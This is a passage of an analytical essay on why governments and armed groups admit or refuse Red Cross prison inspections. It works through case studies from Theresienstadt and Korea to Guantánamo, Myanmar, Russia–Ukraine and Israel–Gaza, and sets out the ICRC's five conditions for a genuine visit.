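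This choice affected many cases. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the reports showed access in 779 country-years between 2009 and 2017, no access in 192, and no clear answer in 307. After filling in some cases and dropping others, the researchers had 877 with access and 259 without. They also excluded refusals that came straight after a year of access, so their results can't explain why a government stops letting delegates in.

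Futsuki and Sekiyama found that governments with smaller economies granted access more often. They think such governments value the aid the ICRC brings, which would raise b. A large country may also find it easier to ignore outside pressure, which would lower r. Governments in armed conflict also granted access more often, with roughly three times the odds in the best-fitting model. This could be because war increases the need for aid, or because it produces captured soldiers, whom a government may be more willing to show to visitors than its political prisoners.

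In countries at peace, governments that killed or tortured more people were less likely to grant access, which suggests they feared exposure. The study did not find this pattern among governments at war, though it had only 264 country-years of data. Its results table shows that effective administration made a difference in wartime but not in peacetime, although the discussion section mistakenly states the reverse.

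They did not find that governments accepted visits to gain international legitimacy, which seems to contradict Jo and Thomson. They measured concern for legitimacy by how often a government urged other countries to improve on killings, torture and similar abuses during United Nations human rights reviews. This is an odd measure, because a government can criticize others without caring much what they think of its prisons. Jo and Thomson's finding about foreign aid doesn't settle the question either, because a government that depends on donors may want their approval or just their money. The two studies agree more closely that governments that need something from outsiders are more likely to let the ICRC in.

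Futsuki and Sekiyama also used reports from 1997 to 2017 to examine what might persuade governments that had been refusing access. Access became more likely after the ICRC had delivered more aid to civilians in the country. Aid to detention centres made no detectable difference, although the data show only whether the ICRC gave any, not how much. High-level meetings may have helped, but the evidence is weak. If meetings had no effect, a link at least this strong would still occur by chance almost 10 per cent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5 per cent. A minister may also agree to a meeting because the government has already begun to trust the ICRC. Nine of the 143 governments in the study refused access in every year with data.

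### When leaders agree and commanders refuse

The people who control the entrance have their own gains and losses, so it is largely wrong to treat a government or a rebel movement as if it made one decision, as the discussion above does. A president may agree to visits while the prison service finds reasons to refuse entry. In eastern Ukraine, armed men at checkpoints stopped monitors whom both Moscow and Kyiv had accepted.

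A foreign minister who admits inspectors may get better relations with donors. The prison governor gets none of that and may lose his job if a delegate finds injured prisoners. Suppose his b is 0, his r is 1, and his e is 3, with no secrets at stake. He refuses because b + r is less than e. If his superiors make clear they will dismiss him for turning delegates away, r might rise to 4, and he would admit them. A leader's consent is therefore most useful to inspectors when it comes with orders that subordinates expect the leader to enforce. This may help explain why rebels with a centralised administration admit the ICRC more often.

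Commanders may also exaggerate the danger of inspection to protect themselves. According to memoirs and records of the Soviet leadership that Coe and Vaynman cite, Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that the army objected to missile inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength, and they overruled it. The Admiralty may have had a similar motive for its warnings about Britain's empty stores, although that shortage was militarily important.

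Leaders can use the division too. A government that wants credit for cooperating without being inspected can announce its consent, then blame local commanders when inspectors are kept out. From outside, it looks much like a government that has lost control of its militias. The ICRC faced a similar problem in Tajikistan, where officials at the highest level met with it repeatedly and then cited a law on detainees under investigation. The law may have prevented them from granting access, or they may have used it to refuse politely.

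## Where prisoner visits were granted and where they were refused

The ICRC gets into most of the prisons it asks to see. In 2004 its delegates visited 571,503 detainees in 2,435 places of detention in more than 80 countries, according to *Protection of detainees* by Aeschlimann (2005), who headed the ICRC's protection division at the time. About three-quarters of the situations in which delegates were visiting prisoners involved no armed conflict, so no treaty obliged the authorities to admit them. But the ICRC has been refused access to prisoners in some of the largest wars of the last hundred years.

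### Germany's Western and Soviet prisoners

During the Second World War, Germany held British, American and Soviet soldiers, sometimes in adjoining compounds of the same camp. ICRC delegates regularly visited the British and Americans, but the Germans kept the delegates away from the Soviet prisoners. About one in 25 of the British and American prisoners died. Germany captured roughly 5.7 million Soviet soldiers, and historians commonly estimate that about three million of them died, most from hunger, disease, cold or shooting.

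Germany, Britain and the United States had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. The Soviet Union had not, and the convention bound its parties only towards one another. The German government used this to argue that it owed Soviet prisoners nothing under the treaty. Its military intelligence office objected in September 1941 that older customary rules still protected them. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, dismissed the objection as a notion from chivalrous warfare that had no place in a war to destroy an ideology. The Soviet Union had offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules of 1907 if Germany did the same, but Germany did not accept.

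Each side could also retaliate against the other's captured soldiers if its own were mistreated. In October 1942 Germany shackled British and Canadian prisoners because Allied raiders had tied up Germans they captured. Britain and Canada responded by shackling German prisoners, and Switzerland helped persuade the governments to stop. After the surrender in Tunisia in May 1943, the Western Allies held well over 100,000 Germans, which gave the German government more reason to be careful about how it treated Allied prisoners.

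The Soviet Union held hostages too, including about 90,000 men captured at Stalingrad, but neither side opened its camps to inspectors. A captive gives his captor leverage only if his own government wants him well treated. In August 1941, Stalin issued an order that described officers who surrendered as deserters and made their families liable to arrest. He was unlikely to open Soviet camps to protect such men.

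Treaty, hostages and ideology all pointed in the same direction for the British and the Soviets, so this comparison can't separate them. Some smaller groups of prisoners help a little:

- France held no German prisoners after its armistice in June 1940, yet delegates could visit the French soldiers in German camps. Germany had other reasons to keep the Vichy government cooperative.
- Italy was a party to the 1929 convention. When it changed sides in 1943, Germany deported about 600,000 Italian soldiers, labelled them "military internees" instead of prisoners of war, and shut the ICRC out.
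- Germany mostly gave Jewish soldiers in British and American uniform the treaty's protection, although it segregated some of them and sent others to a slave labour camp. It shot Jewish soldiers from the Soviet army.

Delegates gained access in the French case even though the other side held no hostages. In the Italian case, the captor got around the treaty by reclassifying its prisoners. The experience of Jewish soldiers is evidence that ideology doesn't fully explain the outcomes, because the same hatred led to very different treatment depending on which army they served in.

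### Korea: one side opened its camps

None of the main belligerents had ratified the 1949 Conventions when the Korean War began, so the treaty position was the same on both sides. The ICRC offered its services to both in June 1950. The United States and South Korea accepted, and delegates visited the United Nations Command's camps. These included the huge camp on Koje island, where guards killed dozens of prisoners during riots in 1952, so the Americans did not limit visits to camps that reflected well on them.

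North Korea announced in July 1950 that it would follow the Geneva rules, but it sent the ICRC the names of about 110 prisoners that summer and then stopped. Neither North Korea nor China, which entered the Korean War in the autumn, ever admitted a delegate to its camps. When the two sides exchanged lists at the armistice talks in December 1951, the United Nations Command named about 132,000 prisoners. North Korea and China named 11,559, far fewer than they had earlier claimed to have captured. More than a third of the roughly 7,000 Americans taken prisoner died in captivity.

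If the Americans had insisted on strict reciprocity, they would have closed their camps to the ICRC within months. They may have kept them open because they hoped the other side would reciprocate, or because they were fighting in the name of the United Nations and wanted to appear worthy of it. Communist officials regarded the ICRC as a Western body, but in 1953 they accepted joint teams from both sides' national Red Cross societies to visit the camps during the final exchange of prisoners. Like the armistice commission, these teams were balanced rather than neutral. The northern side restricted what they could see.

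### Russia and Ukraine: thousands of visits, mostly on one side

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1949 Conventions, so Red Cross delegates have a right to see every prisoner of war either country holds. The delegates had visited more than 9,800 prisoners by the end of August 2026, "mainly in Ukraine", according to The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). Their last visit in Russia was in 2024.

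The ICRC does not publish separate totals. The head of its Moscow delegation said in May 2026 that most of the people visited were Russians and that more specific figures were "strictly confidential information", the Malaysian news agency Bernama (2026) reported. The overall totals still allow a rough inference. ICRC's *Facts and Figures* (2026) for its Ukraine delegation gave 8,094 prisoners visited by the end of 2025. If delegates saw nobody in Russia after 2024, nearly all of the 1,700 or so added by August must be Russians held by Ukraine.

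In February 2026, Ukrainian authorities said Russia held about 7,000 Ukrainians and Ukraine held nearly 4,000 Russians, according to RFE/RL's *Red Cross Chief Says Seeking Greater Access To Prisoners Of War*. In that interview, Pierre Krähenbühl, the ICRC's director-general, thanked Ukraine for its cooperation with the ICRC but would not say how many requests Russia had turned down.

Ukraine has given the ICRC far more access to prisoners than Russia has, but its access is still incomplete. The ICRC describes its visits to a camp for Russian prisoners in Lviv as regular. However, Interfax-Ukraine's *Prison access 'not ideal' on both sides of conflict* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the ICRC's regional director, Ariane Bauer, called access unsatisfactory on both sides and said the ICRC was still asking to see all detainees, including civilians.

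Nearly all the places where Russia detains Ukrainians remain closed to neutral inspectors. razomua.media's *Russia Promised to Allow Access to Its Worst Prisons* counts more than 300 such places, including sites in occupied territory and Belarus, compared with five camps and five temporary facilities in Ukraine. razomua.media is a minor Ukrainian outlet, and nobody can verify its count without access to Russian prisons. In June 2026 Yana Lantratova, Russia's new human rights commissioner, agreed with her Ukrainian counterpart, Dmytro Lubinets, to begin monitoring visits to the places with the worst reported conditions, but they set no dates. Even if Lantratova goes, she would not be a neutral intermediary, because she is an official of the detaining state.

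Russia denies mistreating prisoners, although United Nations investigators have gathered evidence of systematic torture, according to Cyprus Mail's *Red Cross says no access to Ukrainian POWs in two years* (2026). In July 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, travelled to Moscow, where the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told her that Russia would fulfil its obligations under humanitarian law "no matter what". *Russia Wants ICRC to Be Strengthened Based on Independence, Impartiality* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he also praised the ICRC leadership's efforts to be impartial and accused the West of trying to manipulate the organisation. In September the ICRC confirmed that it still had no access to Ukrainian prisoners of war.

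Ukraine demands visits to all of its captured soldiers and disputes how Russia classifies them. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) cites figures from a Ukrainian government body showing that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners now face prosecution. One soldier's wife told Stanovych that whenever families locate a relative, Russia moves him to another prison and they lose contact again. A captured soldier keeps his prisoner-of-war status even if his captor puts him on trial, but delegates will find it hard to ask for a man whom the captor has not admitted to holding.

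### Israel and Gaza: a ban that outlasted the hostages

The ICRC visited Palestinians in Israeli prisons for decades and regularly received lists of their names. Israel stopped both after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. In that attack, Hamas and its allies took about 250 people to Gaza, and never let ICRC delegates visit them. Freiberg reports in *Red Cross meets officials at Israeli detention facility* that the Israeli government cited this refusal as one reason for its ban.

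Four Israeli human rights organisations petitioned the High Court of Justice in 2024 to restore the visits and the lists. In June 2026 the judges unanimously annulled the blanket ban but set no date for visits to resume. Itamar Ben Gvir, the national security minister, accused the court of weakening deterrence. Israeli television reported that the government was trying to delay compliance until after the elections at the end of October.

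On 9 September 2026 an ICRC team toured parts of an Israeli military detention facility and discussed the terms of future visits with the authorities. The ICRC (2026) called the meeting "a step in the right direction", but its team met no detainees. Freiberg writes in *Red Cross to meet Israeli security officials at detention facility* that, before the tour, a spokesperson corrected a television report that visits were about to restart, saying that visits "by definition, include meetings with detainees".

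Israel then gave the ICRC a list of the people it was holding. Yohanan, in *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list*, describes it as the first complete information about detainees from Gaza since the war began. Some families learned from the list that their relatives were alive. Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners* reports that a Palestinian association for missing persons called the list incomplete and asked for all names and places of detention, including military sites. In early November Spoljaric said contacts about resuming visits continued daily.

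A Palestinian prisoners' centre said visits had still not resumed by 25 November, in a statement that appears in Al-Ahed News' *9400 أسير فلسطيني يواجهون الشتاء الرابع بلا ملابس شتوية وأغطية كافية* (2026). Both the centre and the outlet are partisan, but the claim fits what the ICRC had said a month earlier. The centre also said Israeli prisons held more than 9,400 Palestinians.

Hamas released the last living hostages in October 2025, which left nobody in Gaza for delegates to visit in exchange. Israel kept the ban for another eight months, until the court struck it down, and has still not let delegates meet detainees. The official justification, the hostages, may well explain why the government stopped the visits and why most of the public tolerated it, but it doesn't explain why the ban continued after the last living hostages were released.

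### Niger: an armed group that agreed within a week

An armed group has no treaty duty to admit the ICRC in a civil war, but at least one has done so quickly. The Mouvement des Nigériens pour la justice (MNJ), a largely Tuareg movement, took up arms against Niger's government in 2007 and captured government soldiers in the north. It admitted the ICRC within a week, according to David Tuck's 2011 *International Review of the Red Cross* article on detention by armed groups.

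A small desert force has no prison service and probably no hospital, and prisoners eat its food and slow it down. Visiting delegates can bring medicine and letters. Admitting them also lets the rebels present themselves abroad as a disciplined movement with political demands.

Hamas refused visits even though it also had a political wing, territory and foreign supporters, the features that Jo and Thomson associated with access. The hostages' location was among its most valuable secrets because Israeli forces were searching for them, and a delegate's route could have revealed it. In the notation used earlier, p·s was enormous. The MNJ could move its captives across a very large, thinly populated region after a visit, whereas Hamas had to hide its hostages in a small strip of land under constant surveillance.

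### How delegates negotiate

A request for visits usually goes to several offices at once. In 2025 the ICRC's Moscow delegation dealt with the foreign and defence ministries, the emergencies ministry, the human rights and children's commissioners, and both houses of parliament, according to its annual summary, ICRC (2026). It regularly holds confidential talks with the two main ministries. It also spoke to Orthodox, Muslim, Jewish and Buddhist representatives, and gave lectures on the law of war to army officers. Senior people from Geneva travel to Moscow when the local delegation needs help pressing a request.

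The summary's list of contacts, which is not exhaustive, does not include the prison service or military intelligence. According to razomua.media, these bodies control the places of detention. If so, the ICRC may be spending much of its time with officials who cannot grant its requests. A foreign ministry is still a sensible place to start, because it faces some of the consequences when other governments complain.

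Delegates often ask for prisoners' names before they ask to visit. By the end of 2025 the Russian and Ukrainian information bureaux had shared details of 20,670 people, mostly prisoners of war, through the ICRC. A captor concedes much less by providing a list than by allowing a visit, because no outsider enters the prison. The list also puts the captor on record as holding each person named, which officials can't easily deny later, though the captor still decides whom to name.

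Negotiators can also begin with the people who are easiest to agree on. In Korea the two sides exchanged sick and wounded prisoners in April 1953, more than three months before they signed the armistice and released the rest. In 2025 the ICRC took part in 16 operations to return the bodies of soldiers killed in the war between Russia and Ukraine. It also helped more than 50 children join close relatives, and its Moscow staff answered over 45,000 calls from families. Such work gives officials on both sides practice in dealing with each other through the ICRC and a reason not to expel it.

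Futsuki and Sekiyama found that visits became more likely after the ICRC had delivered more aid to civilians, but Russia has not so far followed that pattern. By June 2025 the ICRC had paid out one billion roubles in cash to displaced people there, and that year it sent 37 convoys to occupied Donetsk and Luhansk, yet the prisons stayed closed. One billion roubles is a small sum for the Russian state, which may help explain why it had so little effect. The ICRC also risks teaching a government that it can have the aid, the letters and the dead soldiers' bodies without ever allowing a visit. It could threaten to withdraw these services, but the families would suffer first, and it would be using humanitarian aid to bargain.

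Third states host meetings and sometimes apply pressure. The Russian and Ukrainian human rights commissioners met with ICRC delegates in Belarus in January and December 2025. Qatari officials have helped reunite children with their families. In November 2026, American mediators brought the two governments together in Abu Dhabi, where they agreed to a large prisoner exchange, according to CBS News' *U.S. brokers another Russia-Ukraine prisoner swap*. Jared Kushner, one of the American negotiators, described it as the biggest release so far.

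On 2 December Vladimir Medinsky, the head of the Russian delegation, complained that he had given Ukraine the names of 1,175 prisoners a week earlier but had not received Ukraine's full lists in return. Sputnik's *Russia Handed Ukraine List of 1,175 Prisoners Week Ago* (2026) also reported his claim that Kyiv mainly wanted fighters from the Azov regiment and had little interest in the rest. Sputnik is the Russian government's news agency, and the claim would be useful to Medinsky whether or not it was true, because it suggests to the families of other prisoners that Kyiv has abandoned them.

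Mediators may prefer a prisoner exchange to inspections because freed soldiers are a visible result and the captor doesn't have to let anyone into its prisons. But the prisoners who are left behind gain nothing from the exchange, and it can draw attention away from them.

### How far reciprocity explains the pattern

If parties admitted the ICRC because their opponents did, the two sides of each war should have behaved alike:

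| Conflict | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and the Western Allies | Germany admitted the ICRC | Western Allies admitted it |
| Germany and the Soviet Union | Germany refused | Soviet Union refused |
| Korean War | United Nations Command admitted it | North Korea and China refused |
| Russia and Ukraine, since 2024 | Ukraine admits it, with gaps | Russia refuses |
| Israel and Gaza, since October 2023 | Israel refuses | Hamas refused |

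They did so in three of the five cases. These are famous wars and not a random sample, so the proportion means little. In the two exceptions, the United Nations Command and Ukraine kept admitting delegates for years while getting little or nothing in return. Jo and Thomson's finding of weak reciprocity in civil wars therefore seems to hold in at least some wars between states.

The war in Ukraine shows traces of reciprocity. In late 2022 the ICRC reported a cluster of visits, within a few weeks, to prisoners held by Russia and by Ukraine. This looks like a coordinated opening, but it didn't last. Prisoner exchanges have continued throughout the war, and the two governments bargain over them one for one. Both sides hand over their prisoners at the same time, and either can stop at once if the other cheats. With visits, Ukraine would have to answer a Russian refusal by closing its own camps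 to delegates, which would break the law and offend the governments that arm it. Russia knows this, and Ukraine will probably go on admitting delegates whatever Russia does, so the harm Russia risks by refusing, r in the earlier sum, is small.

Reciprocity thus works only if a government cares how the enemy treats its captured soldiers and believes that the enemy would retaliate. Stalin's government did not care how its captured soldiers were treated. Russia may care about its soldiers and still refuse visits because it does not believe that the enemy would retaliate.

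The desire for legitimacy explains fairly well why some parties in these pairs granted visits. Ukraine depends on Western aid, the United Nations Command fought under an international flag, and the MNJ wanted to be heard abroad. It explains refusals less well, because nearly every government claims to respect humanitarian law, including those that keep delegates out. Russia, for example, gave up nothing when Lavrov offered Spoljaric his assurances.

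The legal status of prisoners explains less than it seems to, because the captor often decides it. Germany reclassified the Italians because it wanted to use them as labour without the treaty's restrictions. Russia has not confirmed many of the Ukrainians whom it now prosecutes. In such cases the captor wants to keep visitors away from the prisoners and chooses a status that helps it do so. Status mattered more in its own right for the Western prisoners of 1939 to 1945, whom Germany mostly treated under the convention even when its ideology favoured doing otherwise.

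That leaves the possibility that captors are hiding abuse. There is considerable evidence of abuse in both current cases. According to razomua.media, United Nations monitors found that 96 per cent of released Ukrainian prisoners of war reported torture or cruel treatment. Reports by Israel's own Public Defender's Office described hunger, medical neglect and systematic violence by guards. The prison service denies this. More than 115 Palestinian prisoners have died in Israeli custody since October 2023, according to Arab 48's *الصليب الأحمر يدخل السجون الإسرائيلية... من دون لقاء الأسرى* (2026).

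But secrecy cannot be the only motive for refusing visits. Russia keeps sending home former prisoners who describe in public what happened to them, while the Red Cross, which it excludes, would have reported in private. Ben Gvir, at least, isn't hiding the harsher conditions he imposed, since he has boasted about them. Officials like him may refuse visits because deprivation is their policy and a delegate would press them to end it.

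A regular visitor can also cause problems for guards without publishing anything. She can ask about a prisoner by name, return to check whether he has new injuries, and tell a minister what prison staff are doing, so that the minister can no longer claim ignorance. If Russian prison officials fear this, they should be most willing to admit delegates where there is least abuse to find. Razomua.media says the few places Russia opened to the ICRC were mostly "showcase" facilities, which is consistent with that prediction, although the claim comes from the Ukrainian side of the war.

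## The minimum terms of a real inspection

In a real inspection, the visitor decides what she sees, whom she meets and whether she returns. On a guided tour, the captor makes these decisions, so he can let her in and still keep her from learning anything. He can walk her through two freshly painted dormitories, introduce her to a prisoner who praises the food, and have her back at the airport by evening.

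The United States invited Manfred Nowak, the UN special rapporteur on torture, and two colleagues to Guantánamo Bay, the naval base in Cuba where it held terrorism suspects. It had already arranged visits there for members of Congress and journalists. In October 2005, Nowak said UN investigators could not accept a "guided tour" of that kind, according to the UN's *Press Conference on Response Received from United States on Access to Guantanamo* (2005).

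### Five conditions

Before it starts visiting, the ICRC asks the authorities to accept five conditions of visit, which the ICRC describes as "non-negotiable". The first four largely repeat Article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention, but the ICRC asks for them outside wars between states too. Each of the five makes a different deception harder:

- Delegates may see all the detainees whom the Geneva Conventions or an access agreement covers, in every place that holds them. A captor who could choose the prisons would show the good ones and keep injured prisoners somewhere else.
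- In each place, delegates may enter all the premises that detainees use. Otherwise the captor could hide people in the very building that the delegates are visiting.
- They may talk in private with detainees whom they select. This guards against hand-picked prisoners, and against frightened ones who say what the guard beside them wants to hear.
- They may come back as often as necessary. A captor can clean up a prison for a day, but it is harder to keep up the pretence for years. Delegates also need to see the same prisoners again to find out whether guards punished them for talking.
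- The authorities provide a list of detainees or let the delegates compile one. Without names, a captor could make someone disappear between two visits.

The conditions depend on one another. A prison director may leave a man off the list of prisoners and have guards move him out on the morning of the visit. A delegate who only compared the list with the occupied cells wouldn't notice, but a prisoner could tell her in a private interview. Delegates also ask prisoners where else they have been held since their arrest, so an interview in a well-run prison can reveal that people have been held at a police station no delegate has visited.

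A private interview therefore requires more than keeping guards away. The delegates choose the spot, such as a cell, the library or the exercise yard, and keep other prisoners from interfering. According to documents the ICRC has collected, it recruits its own interpreters and never uses nationals of the country, because the authorities could put them under pressure. Prisoners can exaggerate or misremember, so delegates check their accounts against other sources and what the delegates themselves have seen.

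The five conditions don't require visits to be unannounced. Aeschlimann lists visits without notice among the extra terms that the ICRC may negotiate, so prison staff often have time to prepare. It is easier for them to paint a cell before the delegates arrive than to change what its occupant remembers.

### One visit, from the first meeting to the return

A visiting team can be one delegate or a dozen people, including a doctor, an engineer, a nutritionist and an interpreter. The visit starts in the director's office. The delegates explain what they want to do, and the director explains how the prison works and what has changed since the last visit. They collect the number of detainees, the list of names and a plan of the buildings.

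Prison staff then accompany the team through the premises, from the kitchens and latrines to the interrogation rooms and disciplinary cells. An escort does little harm at this stage, because a guard's presence doesn't change physical conditions such as a blocked drain. The delegates can compare the building with the plan and hear the staff's own complaints.

The interviews usually take up most of the visit. Suppose a prisoner tells a delegate that guards beat him. She asks whether she may report it, and if he says no, she doesn't pass on his account. If he agrees but seems likely to suffer for it, the ICRC may delay requesting an investigation and ask a more senior official to prevent further beatings.

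Recommendations can harm prisoners too. Moving some of them to another prison is the obvious remedy for overcrowding, but it may take them far from the relatives who bring them food and money.

At the final meeting, the delegates tell the director what they found, propose changes and note his replies. He may be able to have a drain fixed, but overcrowding and shortages of medicine are often beyond his control, so the ICRC also writes to or meets with the prisons department or the health ministry. On the next visit, which may come a day or a year later, delegates look for the prisoners they registered and ask where any missing ones have gone.

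Patricio Bustos, whom Chile's military dictatorship imprisoned in 1975, believed this registration helped protect his life. The ICRC had told his family he was alive, according to its *What we do for detainees*. A survivor's testimony can't show how often registration saves someone, because detainees who died despite being registered can't testify.

### Theresienstadt, June 1944

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in German-occupied Bohemia that the Nazis used as a ghetto and transit camp for Jews. In September 1942 Roland Marti, who led the ICRC's delegation in Germany, asked to visit and check that inmates were receiving the medicine and parcels the ICRC sent. The Germans refused. The ICRC's *Theresienstadt 1944*, a history based on the organisation's archives, describes 22 months of negotiation, during which the Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times while they improved the ghetto's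 appearance.

They agreed on 19 June 1944. Four days later Maurice Rossel, a Swiss doctor who had joined the ICRC only that February, arrived with two Danish officials. The organisers had checked the route several times, told prisoners to wear their best clothes and ordered disabled prisoners to stay off the streets, according to holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross*. In May the Germans had also deported about 7,500 people to Auschwitz, which made the ghetto look less crowded.

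Rossel had almost none of what the ICRC now requires. Nazi officials stayed with him throughout, and he could not leave the route. He could speak to only one adult inmate, Paul Eppstein, the ghetto's Jewish elder, who gave a welcome speech. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war did not cover the ghetto's inmates, so Rossel had no right to a list of them or a second visit.

Rossel wrote his report as he had learned to do in prisoner-of-war camps, with headings such as housing, food and medical care, and he found the conditions acceptable. In those camps, delegates could compare what they saw with what prisoners told them in private. He had no such check at Theresienstadt, so he recorded what the Germans had put on show. He also reported that people were not normally sent on from Theresienstadt, but trains had been taking inmates east since 1942, and in the autumn after his visit the Germans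 deported about 18,000 more to Auschwitz. With a list of names and a second visit, the ICRC could have discovered that people were disappearing.

The ICRC did not publish Rossel's impressions, partly because the Germans might have used them as propaganda. An American official gave this reason in a message summarised in Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt*.

Whether Rossel was fooled is still disputed. Aeschlimann writes that he did not realise what the camp was. The ICRC history argues that he saw through the display. He noted that the ghetto had food unavailable in Prague, and he told his escorts sarcastically that he couldn't understand the delays when everything seemed to be in order. The history also treats some of his 38 photographs as possible hints, but this is weaker evidence, because he could have had other reasons for photographing a fire drill.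 Decades later Rossel told the film director Claude Lanzmann that he stood by the report, according to Oorlogsbronnen's *Maurice Rossel*. Even if he had doubts, readers would have had to infer them, because the report called the conditions acceptable.

Rossel's superiors had good reason to expect a staged visit. The German Red Cross wanted Carl-Jakob Burckhardt, one of the ICRC's most prominent members, whose approval would have been more useful to Germany, but he declined. In the ICRC history's interpretation, the organisation feared it would lose access to other camps if it refused the visit, and it sent a junior man so that it could blame his inexperience if the visit went badly. The ICRC left the visit out of its 1946 report on the concentration camps. According to Aeschlimann, Theresienstadt was one of the main reasons the 1949 Conventions made the visiting procedure binding, including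 interviews without witnesses.

### Guantánamo, 2002 to 2006

The ICRC got private interviews at Guantánamo, but the Americans hid some prisoners from it. Four delegates began work there on 18 January 2002 under an agreement that followed the usual procedures, according to the ICRC (2002).

Guantanamo's 2003 camp manual assigned detainees one of four levels of ICRC access, from unrestricted conversation to no contact. Major General Geoffrey Miller, the commander who authorised the manual, repeatedly told reporters that the ICRC had full access, according to UC Davis' *Manual sheds light on Gitmo detainee treatment*. ICRC spokesman Simon Schorno said in a 2007 newspaper report, reproduced in UC Davis' *Red Cross Monitors Barred from Guantanamo*, that the organisation knew from 2002 to 2004 that it wasn't seeing everyone and had tried to settle the matter confidentially.

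The camp's staff also considered curbing the harsher methods during ICRC visits. Diane Beaver, a military lawyer, suggested this because it was "better not to expose them to any controversial techniques", as quoted in *Double Dipping at Gitmo* (2009), a blog post by the commentator emptywheel. Such a pause conceals the methods only if prisoners can't later tell a delegate what happened before the visit, and the manual's "no access" level prevented that.

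Meanwhile, the CIA was holding other suspects in undisclosed places. ICRC delegates had heard of some of the arrests but never found the men in the American prisons they visited. Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, raised the matter with the US government and was still asking about it more than two years later. The ICRC reported that he met senior officials, including Condoleezza Rice and Donald Rumsfeld, in May 2006 and afterwards deplored the lack of progress.

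That September the United States moved 14 of the CIA's prisoners to Guantánamo, where ICRC delegates could finally see them. American officials said the agency had held fewer than 100 people in secret and now held none, according to Swissinfo's *ICRC visits new Guantanamo detainees*. Four prisoners told the ICRC that they recognised Guantánamo and believed they had been held there for between a week and a year in 2003 or 2004. In that period the Defense Department was assuring the ICRC that it had access to everyone at the base. A US Senate investigation later confirmed that the CIA had held prisoners there in those years.

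Private interviews therefore exposed the gap in the lists only after the government had brought the hidden men out. The ICRC continued its visits and had made 83 to Guantánamo by December 2011, according to its *Persons detained by the US in relation to armed conflict*.

### Myanmar: no visits on weaker terms

In Myanmar the ICRC twice went without visits rather than accept weaker terms. In May 1994 it asked the military government for access to political prisoners, and it waited ten months for an answer. The government's answer took no account of the ICRC's usual procedures, so the ICRC closed its Rangoon office in June 1995. Four years later the government accepted those procedures in a verbal agreement that covered every place of detention, and delegates began their visits at Insein prison.

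In late 2005 officials began to challenge the procedures. They wanted delegates to work alongside government-approved local groups, according to Radio Free Asia's *Burma Blocks Humanitarian Prison Visits* (2006). Khin Yi, the police chief, later complained that the ICRC would not let officials accompany its delegates, according to Dawn's *Myanmar attacks Red Cross*. Since prison staff normally join delegates on the tour of the premises, his complaint probably concerned the interviews. The ICRC rarely condemns a government publicly, but it did so in its press release *Myanmar* (2007), which lists private interviews among the procedures that the authorities had blocked.

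The visits stopped in December 2005, and delegates saw no detainees in Myanmar in 2006. The ICRC still helped families make monthly visits to 745 prisoners it had already registered. It also passed 997 family messages to the prison department and monitored conditions through "reliable and trusted sources", according to the ICRC's annual report for that year. After a cyclone in 2008, the government let the ICRC assess damage in the worst-hit prisons and repair kitchens and water systems. This was useful, but it did not restore delegates' private interviews with detainees.

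Normal visits became possible again only after a reforming government replaced the junta in 2011 and agreed to them, as *Red Cross to resume visits to Myanmar detainees* reports. A prisoner who served a five-year sentence from 2006 would have been released without meeting a delegate. The change of government probably did more to restore access than the ICRC's firmness did.

### Whether to accept partial access

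An intermediary that can see only some prisoners, or only under escort, has to choose between accepting an inadequate visit and leaving everyone unseen.

The best argument for accepting limited access is that the prisoners delegates can reach need help now. Aeschlimann writes that detainees generally worry more about being abandoned than about publicity. A delegate may be the only sympathetic person a prisoner can talk to for months, and her presence can discourage abuse. She can also learn about the prisoners she isn't allowed to see and press for access to them, which is harder to do from Geneva.

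The argument for refusing guided tours is that a captor may choose one over a real inspection he would otherwise accept. Using the earlier sum, suppose a captor gains 5 from a real inspection, counting the harm he avoids by not refusing, and loses 4 through leaks and exposure. He comes out ahead by 1, so he agrees. A guided tour would gain him only 3 in goodwill, but it exposes so little that he would lose only 1. He would come out ahead by 2, so he would choose the tour. If the intermediary never accepts tours, this captor will agree to an inspection.

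A captor with more to hide might lose so much from a real inspection that he would refuse one even if the intermediary turned down his limited tour. Turning it down does nothing for his prisoners, though it does stop him from using the visit to reassure their families. A strict standard therefore helps most when the captor is close to agreeing, but it leaves the prisoners of the worst captors without even a limited visit. An outside evaluator faces much the same choice when an AI developer offers a limited demonstration.

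The UN experts who wanted to visit Guantánamo had asked to send five people for several days. They were willing to send three for one day, in which Nowak hoped to hold about 20 interviews, but they insisted on private conversations with detainees. Nowak argued that he could not apply a lower standard to the United States than to other countries, and China had recently accepted his terms. When Washington would not agree, the experts cancelled because going would "undermine the principles" of their work, according to UN News' *‘Deeply regretting’ US terms, UN rights experts turn down visit to Guantanamo* (2005).

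The experts' refusal hurt prisoners less than an ICRC refusal would have, because ICRC delegates were already visiting the camp. The experts also planned to publish a report whether or not they went, using other evidence. Since they were going to give a public verdict, a supervised visit would have damaged their credibility, and they would have learned little from it.

The ICRC is more flexible about which prisoners it sees than about how it sees them. Its first condition covers only prisoners included by law or an access agreement, so it can start with one category or one prison and negotiate for the rest. It resists giving up private interviews, even briefly. In Israel in September 2026, for instance, it did not count a tour without detainees as a visit. Where it cannot inspect, it may still repair a water system or carry letters, which helps prisoners without suggesting that anyone has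 checked how guards treat them.

The ICRC will sometimes tolerate a breach of the first condition too, as it did at Guantánamo. It kept visiting even though the Americans were hiding people within a camp that it had agreed to inspect in full. Staying was defensible because delegates could talk privately to hundreds of other men there, but it also let Miller cite the ICRC's presence as evidence of openness, and the ICRC's confidentiality made it hard to contradict him.

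Myanmar's current government received similar publicity when a delegate visited Aung San Suu Kyi on 3 August 2026. The army had kept her out of public view since overthrowing her elected government in 2021. The visit followed the standard procedures and included a private conversation, according to ICRC's *Myanmar* (2026). The ICRC had already resumed regular prison visits in the country in late 2024, after a break that began with the pandemic (ICRC, *Myanmar*).

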